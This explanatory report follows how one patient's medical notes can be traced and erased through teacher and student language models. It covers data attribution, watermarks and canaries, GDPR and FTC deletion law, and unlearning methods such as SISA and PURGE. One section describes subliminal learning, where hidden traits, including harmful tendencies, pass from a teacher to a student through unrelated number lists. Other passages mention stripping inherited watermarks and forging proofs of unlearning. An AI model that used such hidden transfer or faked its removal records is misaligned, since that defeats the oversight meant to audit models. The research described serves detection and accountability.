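The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, so researchers approximate it. The derivation also assumes that training ends at a single lowest point, which is unrealistic for a neural network. An alternative called unrolling follows the record's effect through every training step, but small errors can accumulate.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that existing trajectory-based methods assume a simpler training algorithm than most developers use. Correcting this raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2 at the highest learning rate tested. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation with the corrected method was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. The error also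 grew the longer training continued after the model had seen a record.

The estimate can become useless over a full training run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic, estimated the influence of each 512-token block, and then retrained without some of the blocks. In an 86-million-parameter model, the numbers in the calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Growth of 0.4% over 30,518 steps multiplies a number by more than 10⁵². The calculation overflowed for 44.7% of the blocks. Limiting the growth produced finite scores, but their correlation with the retraining results was only about 0.2, too low to distinguish from chance with so few retrained models.

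Estimates over 100 steps were much better, with correlations of 0.86 or higher in all four periods tested on a model with 152 million parameters. But when Lee and colleagues changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the new rankings of individual blocks had almost no correlation with the old ones. Patterns across whole categories of text, such as worked examples, did carry over to the new runs.

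This suggests that the hospital might be able to estimate which kinds of notes shape a model long before it could show that Varga's note does. It might also find that her note affected one particular training run without learning how including it usually affects a model. For a distilled student, the hospital would need two such calculations, one for the teacher and one for the student, and errors in the first carry over into the second.

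### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student acquires something from its teacher that a reader could not find in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues described it in a 2025 preprint, which *Nature* published in 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they prompted GPT-4.1 to prefer a certain animal or tree, had it produce only numbers, and trained a student on them. The student then named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Training on code written by the teacher had a similar effect. A student trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies also produced harmful outputs, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

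Hadley and Gultepe (2026) replicated the effect under strict filtering in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They asked each teacher to continue a short list of whole numbers and kept only answers that consisted entirely of positive whole numbers below 1,000 with a consistent separator. The students still acquired the preference from the 30,000 answers collected for each animal. Adding random noise to the parameters that teacher and student shared made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. Hadley and Gultepe take this as evidence that accidental features of the shared parameters carry the preference, rather than a meaningful link between animals and numbers.

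Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about students that start from the same parameters as their teachers. Under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in the teacher's direction, even if the outputs have nothing to do with the trait. A simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher has moved a small distance Δ from the shared starting point. On any inputs, its outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J describes how the outputs respond to each parameter. One small step to reduce the squared difference moves the student by η × JᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

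Δ · (η × JᵀJΔ) = η × ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or, if their outputs are identical, stays where it is. The same algebra applies to the part of Δ that Varga's note caused, so to a first approximation, some of that part could pass to the student through unrelated outputs. But the theorem sets no minimum size for the effect, and one note among thousands contributes very little to Δ. A slight movement towards the teacher also doesn't mean that the student can state her diagnosis.

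Researchers disagree about whether the teacher and student models need to share a starting point. Hadley and Gultepe argue that they must, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between models with different starting points. They trained students on number lists from teachers with a favourite animal, and counted how often a student's preference for that animal was stronger than that of every student in a control group.

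| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared start therefore made this kind of transfer much stronger between Pythia models, but it was not essential. It made no such difference between OLMo models that had trained on different text, where 37% of students exceeded every control with or without a shared start. Pairs built from the same model also had no consistent advantage in the on-policy distillation experiments, where a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs.

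Tang, Anand and Paulo also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies. The random lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. Some of the signal can therefore lie in simple frequencies, like the shifted average in the blood test example.

### A test with a personal record

These experiments show that traits can pass through unrelated data, but not that personal records can. A single record influences a teacher far less than the instructions and fine-tuning that created these preferences, and it links several specific facts to one person.

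*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that a specific secret in a model's prompt can leave a trace in lists of unrelated numbers, but the researchers did not train a student model on those lists. Mitchell and colleagues traced planted emails into a second model, but they did so through synthetic emails on similar business subjects rather than unrelated data.

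A test combining the two would train half the teachers on a record in which an invented patient takes one fictional drug, and the other half on the same record with a different fictional drug. Each teacher would then generate only lists of numbers, and the researchers would filter the lists and train a student on them. If students consistently gave a higher probability to the drug in their own teacher's record, a personal fact would have passed through unrelated data. The researchers would also vary the number of copies of the record and use students that start from a different model, to see whether the result is relevant to ordinary patients.

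### Tracing a trait back to its source

Little work has been published on data attribution across distillation. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tried to find the parts of the teacher's number lists that had passed on a favourite animal. For a preference for dogs in Qwen2.5-3B, training on the tenth of the tokens that their best method ranked highest had the same effect as training on all of them. The method separated the tokens less well for elephants. When the researchers ranked whole lists instead of tokens, almost every result for OLMo-3-7B was indistinguishable from zero.

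The strongest results came from comparing several teachers with different favourite animals. The tokens on which these teachers would choose differently, called divergence tokens, carried much of the preference. A hospital could apply this by training some teachers with Varga's notes and some without, then looking for places where the two groups write different words. It would need several teachers in each group, because ordinary variation between training runs would also produce differences.

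Even a perfect result from Weckbecker and colleagues would trace the student's behaviour only to the teacher's outputs. They did not attempt the second step of tracing it to one of the teacher's own training records. Working backwards from a trait can also lead to the wrong source, because students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's, as Zhao and Zhong found.

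### Watermarks that reach the student

A developer can make tracing easier by marking the teacher's text in advance. In a common type of watermark, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list at each position. The teacher slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. A reader notices nothing, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens in a text:

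z = (green tokens − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of tokens and γ is the share expected to be green by chance. A student that trains on enough marked text learns a weak preference for green tokens. If 51% of its tokens are green when chance would give 50%, z is 0.6 for 1,000 tokens and 6.3 for 100,000. If the tokens were independent, a z of 6.3 would arise by chance less than once in a billion tests.

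Sander and colleagues called this inheritance radioactivity. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) reports that its method can identify with high confidence whether a developer fine-tuned a model on watermarked outputs.

In later experiments, watermarks were harder to detect in a student's text when the green list depended on more preceding tokens. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, trained students on 200,000 watermarked questions and answers. With one preceding token, 10,000 tokens of a student's text were ample to detect the watermark. With two, one scheme needed hundreds of thousands of tokens, and the other, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, was undetectable in a million. With three, neither scheme left a detectable watermark. Pan and colleagues also removed the inherited watermarks in every setting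 they tried, and one of their methods did so without noticeably harming the student's performance.

*TextSeal* (2026) describes a more recent mark. A tester checks for it by giving the student the marked training text and recording which token it predicts at each position, excluding predictions the student could have copied from the text it was given. The tester needs access to both the student and the training text. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a mark that reaches a student that receives only numerical scores for its own answers and none of the teacher's text. This mark remained detectable after further training, but deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it.

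The teacher is harder to identify without a watermark. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) uses grammatical patterns in the student's writing to choose among five possible teachers. Its method performs well above chance but is far from reliable. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares only the models' answers and notes that closely related teachers may be too similar to tell apart.

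All these methods can identify a teacher model but not an individual patient. A hospital could in principle use a different watermark key for the text derived from each patient's notes. But Pan and colleagues found that student models hardly learn the watermark's token preferences after rare sequences of tokens, so a key used for only a few notes would probably leave no detectable trace.

### Traps in documents

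A trap is a canary that someone places in their own documents to find out whether others train on them. Suppose the hospital writes 1,000 versions of an unusual sentence, picks one at random, and puts it in a document. Later it measures the probability that a suspect model gives to each version. If the model has learned nothing from the document, the chosen version has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving the highest probability. This holds even if some versions are easier to predict than others, because the hospital chose at random.

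The trap has to survive the teacher's rewriting or generation, so unusual but readable text should work better than a random string, as it did in the audit by Mitchell and colleagues. Whoever sets the trap may not need to know exactly which model will train on it. Canaries written by a small Gemma model were perfectly detectable in a larger Gemma model that trained directly on ten copies of each, but the two models are closely related.

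Varga cannot easily add sentences to her own medical notes, and it would be unsafe for her doctor to add false ones. The hospital could instead put the trap in the record of an invented patient. A positive result would then show that someone had trained on the hospital's data or on text derived from it, but not that Varga's notes had any effect. If the invented record had also been public, the result would not show that the information had come through the teacher either.

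### What provenance records add

Provenance records, or lineage, show which data went into each model or dataset and which model produced each output. They can preserve links that no test on the student model could recover. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (2026) compares two cases in which the synthetic item, the training run and the resulting behaviour are identical, but the item came from a different source in each. If nobody recorded the source, no later analysis can distinguish the two cases.

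How specific these records can be depends on how the synthetic notes are generated. If a model rewrites one note at a time, the hospital can link each synthetic note to one patient, but if a generator has trained on every note, the hospital can only list all the patients whose notes were in the training data.

Even a complete record does not show how large an influence was. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) notes that two training examples with the same origin may affect a model very differently. *Traceprop* (2026) finds that existing attribution tools are not connected to lineage and that lineage tools provide no attribution scores. The table compares what each method could establish about Varga.

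| Method | What a positive result supports | What the tester needs | Does it identify Varga? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong membership test | The teacher probably trained on her record | Her record, comparison models and usually the student's probabilities | Yes, but it shows no effect on a given answer |
| Retraining with and without her notes | Her notes change a certain behaviour on average | All the training data and a great deal of computing | Yes |
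| First-order estimate | Her notes probably affected this training run | Both models, their training data and usually their training history | Only if retraining confirms the estimate |
| Watermark | The student learned from the teacher's outputs | The key and enough of the student's text | No |
| Trap | Someone trained on the document or on text derived from it | The unused versions and the student's probabilities | Only if the trap was in her notes alone |
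| Provenance records | Her notes went into a certain teacher or dataset | Access to complete and accurate records | Yes, but they show no effect |

The hospital can use all six methods on its own models, but Varga, who can only question a company's student, can use almost none of them. Evidence that convinces the hospital may not convince anyone else. To make a trap credible, the hospital could deposit all 1,000 versions and the random choice with an independent party before publishing the document. For a watermark test, the hospital must either share its key with the tester or ask others to trust its own count. Provenance records are only as trustworthy as the organisation that keeps them, unless an outside auditor can check them against the files used in training.

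## What erasure rights reach in a chain of models

Suppose the hospital is in the European Union. It has trained the teacher model on Varga's notes, sold a synthetic dataset to a drug company and released a student model for anyone to download. Varga then asks the hospital to delete her data. The hospital can find her notes in its files, but the GDPR obliges it to act on the teacher, the dataset or the student only if they contain personal data about her.

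### When a model counts as personal data

Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, personal data is information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. The test for identifiability in Recital 26, part of the law's explanatory preamble, covers every means of identification that the controller (the organisation responsible for the data) or another person is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. A note without a name can still be personal data if a colleague could recognise Varga from her unusual combination of illnesses. Anonymous information falls outside the GDPR, so nobody has a right to have it erased.

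The EDPB applied this test to AI models in its 2024 Opinion and concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because its parameters may still hold the information in mathematical form. A developer can call such a model anonymous only if two risks are insignificant. One is that someone extracts personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by probabilistic methods. The other is that someone obtains such data by querying the model, even by accident.

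Both risks must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. Aerni and colleagues' "name and shame" defence, which exposes one patient and protects the rest, would fail this test.

Regulators are to consider how unusual the training records are, what else an attacker might know, and who can get hold of the model. A student that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than a teacher that only hospital staff can use, although the hospital has to allow for a leak of the teacher. The EDPB lists membership inference among the attacks to test, and warns that passing a test shows resistance only to the attacks tried. The hospital has to document all this. If its documents do not convince a regulator that it took effective measures, the regulator can find it in breach without first extracting anyone's data.

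The Opinion covers only models trained on personal data. That clearly includes the teacher, but it includes the student only if the teacher's outputs contained personal data, which the hospital may not know until it tests them. Under the EDPB's reasoning, the answer depends on what information someone could extract from the student, however many models separate it from the notes.

### The argument that models store no personal data

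*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), takes the opposite view. Its first thesis is that merely storing a language model is not processing under the GDPR, because the model contains no personal data. *Do large language models store personal data?* (poklaszlo, 2024) sets out this thesis in full.

The argument is that a model's parameters reflect how tokens follow one another across the whole training set, so the model has no entry for Varga to look up or delete. Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) quotes the authority's conclusion that a trained model lacks a "direct, targeted association to individuals".

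Hamburg accepts that a chatbot's inputs and outputs can be personal data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, people can ask the provider or operator to tell them about this data, correct it or delete it. Varga could demand that the hospital's chatbot stop stating her diagnosis, but not that the teacher model be changed.

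This view has the practical advantage of directing her request to something the hospital can find and block. But the lack of a readable entry is weak evidence that the information is gone. A compressed file has no readable entry for her either, and the EDPB points out that encoded information can still relate to a person if software can recover it. Li and colleagues' medical models reproduced thousands of identifying details from their training records, so at least some models hold recoverable information.

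Other German authorities also disagree with Hamburg. The federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. According to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*, Baden-Württemberg's authority notes that a person may be identifiable from data coded as numbers. The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) takes the middle position that whether a model contains personal data depends on who writes the prompts and who can see the outputs.

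The EDPB published its Opinion five months after the Hamburg paper and expects national regulators to take "utmost account" of the Opinion. A hospital would be taking a considerable risk if it refused Varga's request on the Hamburg paper's reasoning alone.

### Whose ability to identify her counts

The people who hold the synthetic dataset may know much less about Varga than the hospital does. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), usually called EDPS v SRB, concerns this kind of difference in knowledge. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It sent some to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so a reader needed separate information to link them to the people who wrote them. Several of the people who had commented complained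 that nobody had told them about Deloitte. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does.

The Court held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could link them to their authors. Under the full judgment, which Lexploria republishes, they might not be personal data for Deloitte, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify the authors in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other data. A means of identification does not count if the law forbids it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and work.

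Suppose the hospital made its synthetic dataset by rewriting one note at a time, and kept a list of which patient each synthetic note came from. If Varga's rewritten note still contains her diagnosis, it probably remains personal data for the hospital, though it may be anonymous for the drug company, which doesn't have the list. Destroying the list would strengthen the hospital's claim that the note is anonymous, but the hospital could then no longer find her note to withdraw it.

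If the dataset came instead from a generator trained on all the notes, no such list can exist. The question is then whether any synthetic note reproduces enough of Varga's history for someone to recognise her.

The Court also said that if a holder passes data to people who have reasonable means of identifying someone, the data are personal for those people and, indirectly, for the holder. This matters most for the released student model, because the hospital doesn't know who will download it. An insurer or a relative may already know enough about Varga to recognise her in the model's answers. The model could therefore be harder to call anonymous than a dataset sold to one company under a strict contract, even if the model contains less information about her.

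### The proposed change to the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The provision on later recipients would have helped a drug company that wanted to pass on the synthetic dataset, since the Court had given weight to what such recipients could find out.

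The member states rejected the change. A February 2026 draft dropped it, according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. An April working paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed a new Article 29a instead. The article would move part of Recital 26 into the body of the law and have the EDPB issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation prevents others from identifying a person.

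Negotiations then stalled. EDRi, a digital rights network that opposes the package, reports in *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) that Germany and Poland led a group of states that blocked the text in June. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that this position keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation.

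The European Parliament has to settle its own position before negotiations can begin. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, one of the members leading Parliament's work, said the definition of personal data should stay as it is. The old definition is therefore still in force in December 2026, and the Commission's version has little support among the lawmakers who have to approve it.

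Another part of the package, the Council's Article 88bis, may affect erasure more. The campaign group noyb objects in *AI* (2026) that the article would make it generally lawful to process personal data "in the context of AI". Varga would then find it harder to argue that a developer had trained on her data unlawfully, although she could still object under Article 21. The hospital also needs a separate exception to process health data. The April paper would have limited the new exception for sensitive data in AI to data that turn up incidentally, which would not cover a hospital that deliberately trains on medical notes.

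### When the hospital owes erasure

Personal data do not have to be deleted merely because someone asks. Article 17(1) of the GDPR lists six grounds, of which four could apply to Varga:

- The hospital no longer needs the data for the purpose it collected or used them for.
- She withdraws her consent, and the hospital has no other legal basis.
- She objects to the processing, and the hospital has no overriding reason to continue.
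- The hospital processed the data unlawfully.

Withdrawing consent does not make the earlier training unlawful, but the hospital then needs another legal basis for whatever personal data it still holds, including any in the teacher model.

Article 17(3) sets out exceptions to the right to erasure. The law often requires hospitals to keep medical records for years, so Varga may be unable to have the original note erased. That duty would not usually justify keeping a second copy in a training file. Another exception applies when erasure would seriously impair scientific research. Removing one patient from the training file will rarely do that, but the hospital could argue that retraining the teacher would. It might then have to remove her data from the file but not retrain the teacher.

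Regulators can also act without an erasure request. The EDPB says that when a developer has trained on data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model. They must weigh the gravity of the breach, the risk to people, the amount of data and the cost, and may consider whether retraining would be enough. A regulator is therefore unlikely to order a teacher model erased over one patient's notes, but might do so if the hospital had unlawfully used every patient's notes.

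Neither the GDPR nor the Opinion sets a technical standard for erasing a person's data from a model's parameters. The EDPB does mention techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training, which it lists among measures that can help a developer justify its processing by going further than the law requires.

### Passing the request along the chain

If the hospital does erase Varga's data, Article 19 requires it to tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. She can also ask who the recipients are. The hospital can easily name the drug company. If it kept its list, it can also give the company the number of the synthetic note to delete, and the company could comply without learning who Varga is.

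It's uncertain whether Article 19 applies if the note is personal data for the hospital but anonymous for the company. In EDPS v SRB, the Court held that the SRB had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, whether or not the comments were personal data from Deloitte's point of view. Varga could argue that the hospital's point of view should likewise decide whether it must notify the company of the erasure. But the Court reasoned that the duty to inform arises when an organisation collects data, before any transfer. The hospital could reply that this reasoning doesn't apply to Article 19, because that duty arises after the transfer.

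Article 17(2) adds a weaker duty for data that a controller has made public. The hospital must take reasonable steps, given the technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that Varga wants them to erase links to her data and copies of it. If the released student contains her data, the hospital could post a notice where people download it and offer a replacement. It would not have to track down every copy. The article does not say whether another student trained on the released student's answers counts as a "copy or replication" of the data.

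If an unlawfully trained model still contains personal data, the EDPB says that a company should check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach before it deploys the model. The developer may also have to notify the company of any erasure under Article 19. If the model is truly anonymous, the EDPB says that the GDPR doesn't apply to its operation and that the earlier breach doesn't make later use unlawful.

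The EDPB's three scenarios each follow a single model from its developer to its user. If the last point also applies to distillation, a hospital could train a teacher unlawfully, distil an anonymous student from it, delete the teacher when a regulator ordered it to, and keep the student. The EDPB leaves regulators some room to prevent this, because they can act against the step that makes a model anonymous as well as against the original training. Distillation would be such a step if the hospital used it to make the model anonymous, but the Opinion does not say what a regulator could then order the hospital to do with the student.

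### Students made without permission

Outsiders can also train student models. If the hospital offers a public chatbot based on its teacher model, anyone can collect the chatbot's answers and train on them, even if the terms of use forbid it. Someone could also download the released student and distil another model from it.

The hospital may then have nobody it can notify. The person who collected the answers probably counts as a recipient if the answers contained personal data, but Article 19 excuses the hospital when notice is impossible. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic linked the accounts to named laboratories, but it has far more resources to investigate than a hospital does. A watermark would help only once the hospital had a suspect,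 because someone has to test a particular student model for it.

An outsider who decides to train a student model on answers that contain Varga's data also becomes a controller and needs a legal basis. Varga could send the outsider a separate erasure request, but she would first have to know that the student model exists. If its maker is outside the EU, the GDPR applies only in certain cases, mainly when the maker offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there.

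Unauthorised distillation might also count as a personal data breach, which under the GDPR includes a breach of security that leads to unauthorised disclosure of personal data. The hospital would then usually have to tell its regulator within 72 hours, and tell Varga if the risk to her was high. It is unclear whether collecting answers from a service open to everyone breaches security. Even if it does, Varga would learn only that her data had leaked, and the student model would still contain them.

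### Deletion orders in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has applied a simpler test for deletion, based on where a model came from. It has settled several cases on terms that require a company to destroy models built from data it had obtained or used improperly.

In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete the face recognition models it had developed with its users' photos. A 2022 settlement over Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, required the deletion of any model or algorithm developed "in whole or in part" with children's information collected without proper parental consent. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its face recognition system and any models derived from them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

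Nobody had to show that these models could reproduce a photograph or a child's details. A student model trained on their outputs arguably also derives in part from the original data, however little it reveals. But none of the three orders mentions distillation, and each is a settlement with one company, so a separate firm that had distilled the model would not automatically have to delete its student. Varga could not demand such an order herself, and the FTC's ordinary powers do not cover most non-profit organisations, which run many American hospitals.

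California gives individuals a right to deletion, and a 2024 law, AB 1008, clarified how it relates to AI. Since January 2025, the state's privacy act has specified that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". This is almost the opposite of Hamburg's position.

The right is narrower than that definition suggests. People can have a business delete information that it collected from them, and the business must pass the request on to any third parties it sold the information to, unless that is impossible or disproportionately difficult. A company that trained a student model on another firm's outputs collected nothing from the person directly. The act also exempts patient information covered by health privacy laws, so it would not normally help Varga against a hospital. Someone who had typed the same facts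 into a commercial wellness app would have a better claim.

### How each kind of trace would fare

No European regulator or court appears to have decided whether a distilled student or a synthetic dataset contains the personal data of people in the original records. The closest rulings concern copyright, and they reached different results. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorised. The same month, the High Court in London held that an image generator that stored no pictures was not an infringing copy of them. The table is therefore an interpretation of the existing tests.

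| Trace in the student | EDPB's Opinion | Hamburg's paper | California's definition | FTC orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about Varga that users can extract | Covered | Covers the output, not the model | Covered | Depends only on the student's origin |
| Evidence that her note was a member | Covered if an attack is realistic | Model not covered | Unclear | Depends only on the student's origin |
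| A diffuse shift in many answers | Probably not covered | Model not covered | Probably not covered | Depends only on the student's origin |

Extractable text is the easiest case, but under the EDPB's test a regulator would still have to decide how many attempts an attacker is reasonably likely to make. Almost anyone could extract a sentence from Varga's note that the student completes once in a hundred attempts, but that may not be true of a sentence it completes once in 100,000.

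Membership is harder to classify. The fact that Varga attended an HIV clinic is information about her, and the EDPB accepts that information inferred from a model can be personal data even if it is inaccurate. An attack that needs thousands of shadow models and her complete record might not be a reasonably likely means, but one that needs a few hours of computing might be, at least for an insurer. Because Recital 26 takes account of new technology, a student that was anonymous when the hospital released it could become personal data after someone publishes a better attack.

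A diffuse shift will usually fall outside the GDPR. If Varga's blood test slightly moves the average of 1,000 readings, the average still describes the group, and Recital 162 treats such statistical results as aggregate data. A harder case comes from Knolle and colleagues, who found that including a patient's old records could change a model's predictions about that same patient years later. Under the Court's case law, information can also relate to a person through its effects, so Varga might argue that parameters that distort her later diagnosis relate to her, but no court has tested that argument on a model.

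The hospital should test the teacher, the dataset and the student before it deletes Varga's note, because the strongest membership tests need the record itself. If it deletes the note first, it can no longer check whether anyone can tell from the student that she was in the training data, unless she supplies a copy. Article 11 does not require the hospital to keep her data just so that it can identify her later.

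## How one person's influence is removed along the chain

If the hospital deletes Varga's notes from its training file and retrains the teacher, the student and the synthetic dataset do not change, because both are separate files made from the old teacher's outputs. To remove her influence from all three, the hospital has to work through the chain in order, starting with the teacher.

### What exact removal requires

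Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, give the standard definition of exact removal. Training on a record and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. The definition refers to a distribution because training involves random choices, so nobody can check it by inspecting a single model. The hospital has to show that its procedure meets the definition, and for a chain of models that procedure has five steps:

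1. Delete every copy of Varga's notes from the training file.
2. Retrain the teacher from a saved state that predates her notes, or from scratch.
3. Have the new teacher produce all the labels and synthetic records again.
4. Retrain every student on the new outputs, starting from parameters that the old teacher never influenced.
5. Repeat any choice that relied on the old models, such as a list of memorised passages to leave out.

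S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, state the underlying rule that the computation producing a model must never use the deleted record or anything derived from a model that used it. Models in their ensemble can teach one another, so they keep a graph with an arrow from each teacher to each model it taught. When someone's data is deleted, they retrain the affected model and every model that can be reached from it by following the arrows, which in the worst case means the whole ensemble. The hospital could keep a similar graph for its students and datasets. *When Unlearning Fails* (2026) describes a similar loop in networks of AI agents, where one version of a model collects the data that trains the next, so both the model and the data it collected need cleaning.

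Varga would still have to trust the hospital's account of what it did. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) cites earlier work on forged proofs of removal. A model's owner can produce a training log that omits Varga's notes but ends in the same parameters as a run that used them. An independent auditor could watch the retraining, at extra cost.

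### Splitting the data so that less needs retraining

Full retraining for every request would take a lot of computation. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced, Aggregated training) to reduce this without weakening the guarantee. It divides the records into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no information passing between them. Each model receives its shard in slices, and the developer saves its parameters before adding each new slice. The system answers a question by taking a vote among the models or averaging their predictions.

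Suppose the hospital divides 10,000 patients into 20 shards, each with 50 slices of ten patients. If Varga is in slice 31 of shard 7, the hospital restores the parameters it saved after slice 30, removes her notes and trains that shard's model on the remaining slices. The other 19 models were not trained on her notes and need no change.

Using 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed eight deletion requests on shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, they processed 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. This measure counted an answer as right if the true label was among the model's top five. Starting from a pretrained model reduced the drop to about two points.

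Sharding saves less retraining as deletion requests accumulate, because the requests fall in different shards. Eight random requests affect 6.7 of 20 shards on average, and 39 affect 17.3. Likewise, if the hospital scattered 20 of Varga's notes at random, they would land in about 13 shards, so it should keep all of a patient's notes in one shard.

SISA's guarantee also assumes that people don't decide whether to request deletion by looking at the published model. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) gives the example of a man who queries a model, sees that it doesn't repeat his personal information, and makes no request. Many people would probably decide this way. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) extends the guarantee to requests that depend on the published model, if the developer draws the shards independently of one another.

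The method also works for synthetic data. In *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023), each shard's model generates records, and the developer combines these records into one dataset. If 20 generators each produced 5,000 notes, the hospital would replace only the 5,000 that came from Varga's shard. But each generator would have less data to learn from.

### Why a student undoes the separation

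Now suppose the hospital uses an ensemble of eight teachers to label 40,000 public case reports and trains a student on the averaged probabilities. Varga's notes were in one teacher's shard. For one report, that teacher assigned HIV a probability of 90% before retraining and 82% after, so the average of the eight falls by one percentage point. Every other label can shift too, because the retrained teacher contributed to all of them.

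Splitting the student into shards doesn't help, since every shard contains labels from the old teacher. Quan, Li and Montana (2025) point out in *Efficient Verified Machine Unlearning for Distillation* that the hospital would have to retrain the whole student after any deletion from any teacher.

### PURGE: separate teachers for separate parts of the student

Quan and colleagues' solution, PURGE (Partitioned Unlearning with Retraining Guarantee for Ensembles), divides the student into parts and gives each part its own group of teachers, so no teacher influences more than one part. PURGE averages the parts' predictions only when the student answers a question.

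With eight teachers and four student parts, each part has two teachers and 10,000 case reports. Call the first part's teachers A and B. Its training goes as follows:

1. Teacher A labels the first 5,000 reports. The student part trains on them, and the hospital saves its parameters.
2. Teachers A and B label the other 5,000 together, by averaging their probabilities. The student part then trains on all 10,000.

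If Varga's notes were in B's training data, the hospital retrains B, relabels the second 5,000 reports, restores the saved parameters and repeats step 2. If her notes were in A's data, it has to relabel all 10,000 reports and repeat both steps. The other three parts stay as they are.

Suppose each step makes ten passes through its data. Training one part then takes 50,000 report readings in step 1 and 100,000 in step 2, so the whole student takes 600,000. A deletion from B costs 100,000 readings and one from A costs 150,000. The average is 125,000, which makes PURGE 4.8 times as fast as retraining the whole student. Quan and colleagues derive the general formula:

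speed-up = N × (6c²r + 6c) / (4c²r + 3cr + 3c − r + 3)

N is the number of student parts, c is the number of teachers per part, and r is the number of slices the developer divides each teacher's batch of reports into. In the example, r is 1. The table applies the formula to the same eight teachers and 40,000 reports.

| Student parts | Teachers per part | Reports per part | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
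| 1 | 8 | 40,000 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 20,000 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 10,000 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 1 | 5,000 | 8.0 |

In their main speed test, Quan and colleagues sent 100 deletion requests to an ensemble of 32 teachers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With the student split into 32 parts, PURGE updated it about 32 times as fast as full retraining, as the formula predicts. These times exclude retraining the teachers and relabelling the data.

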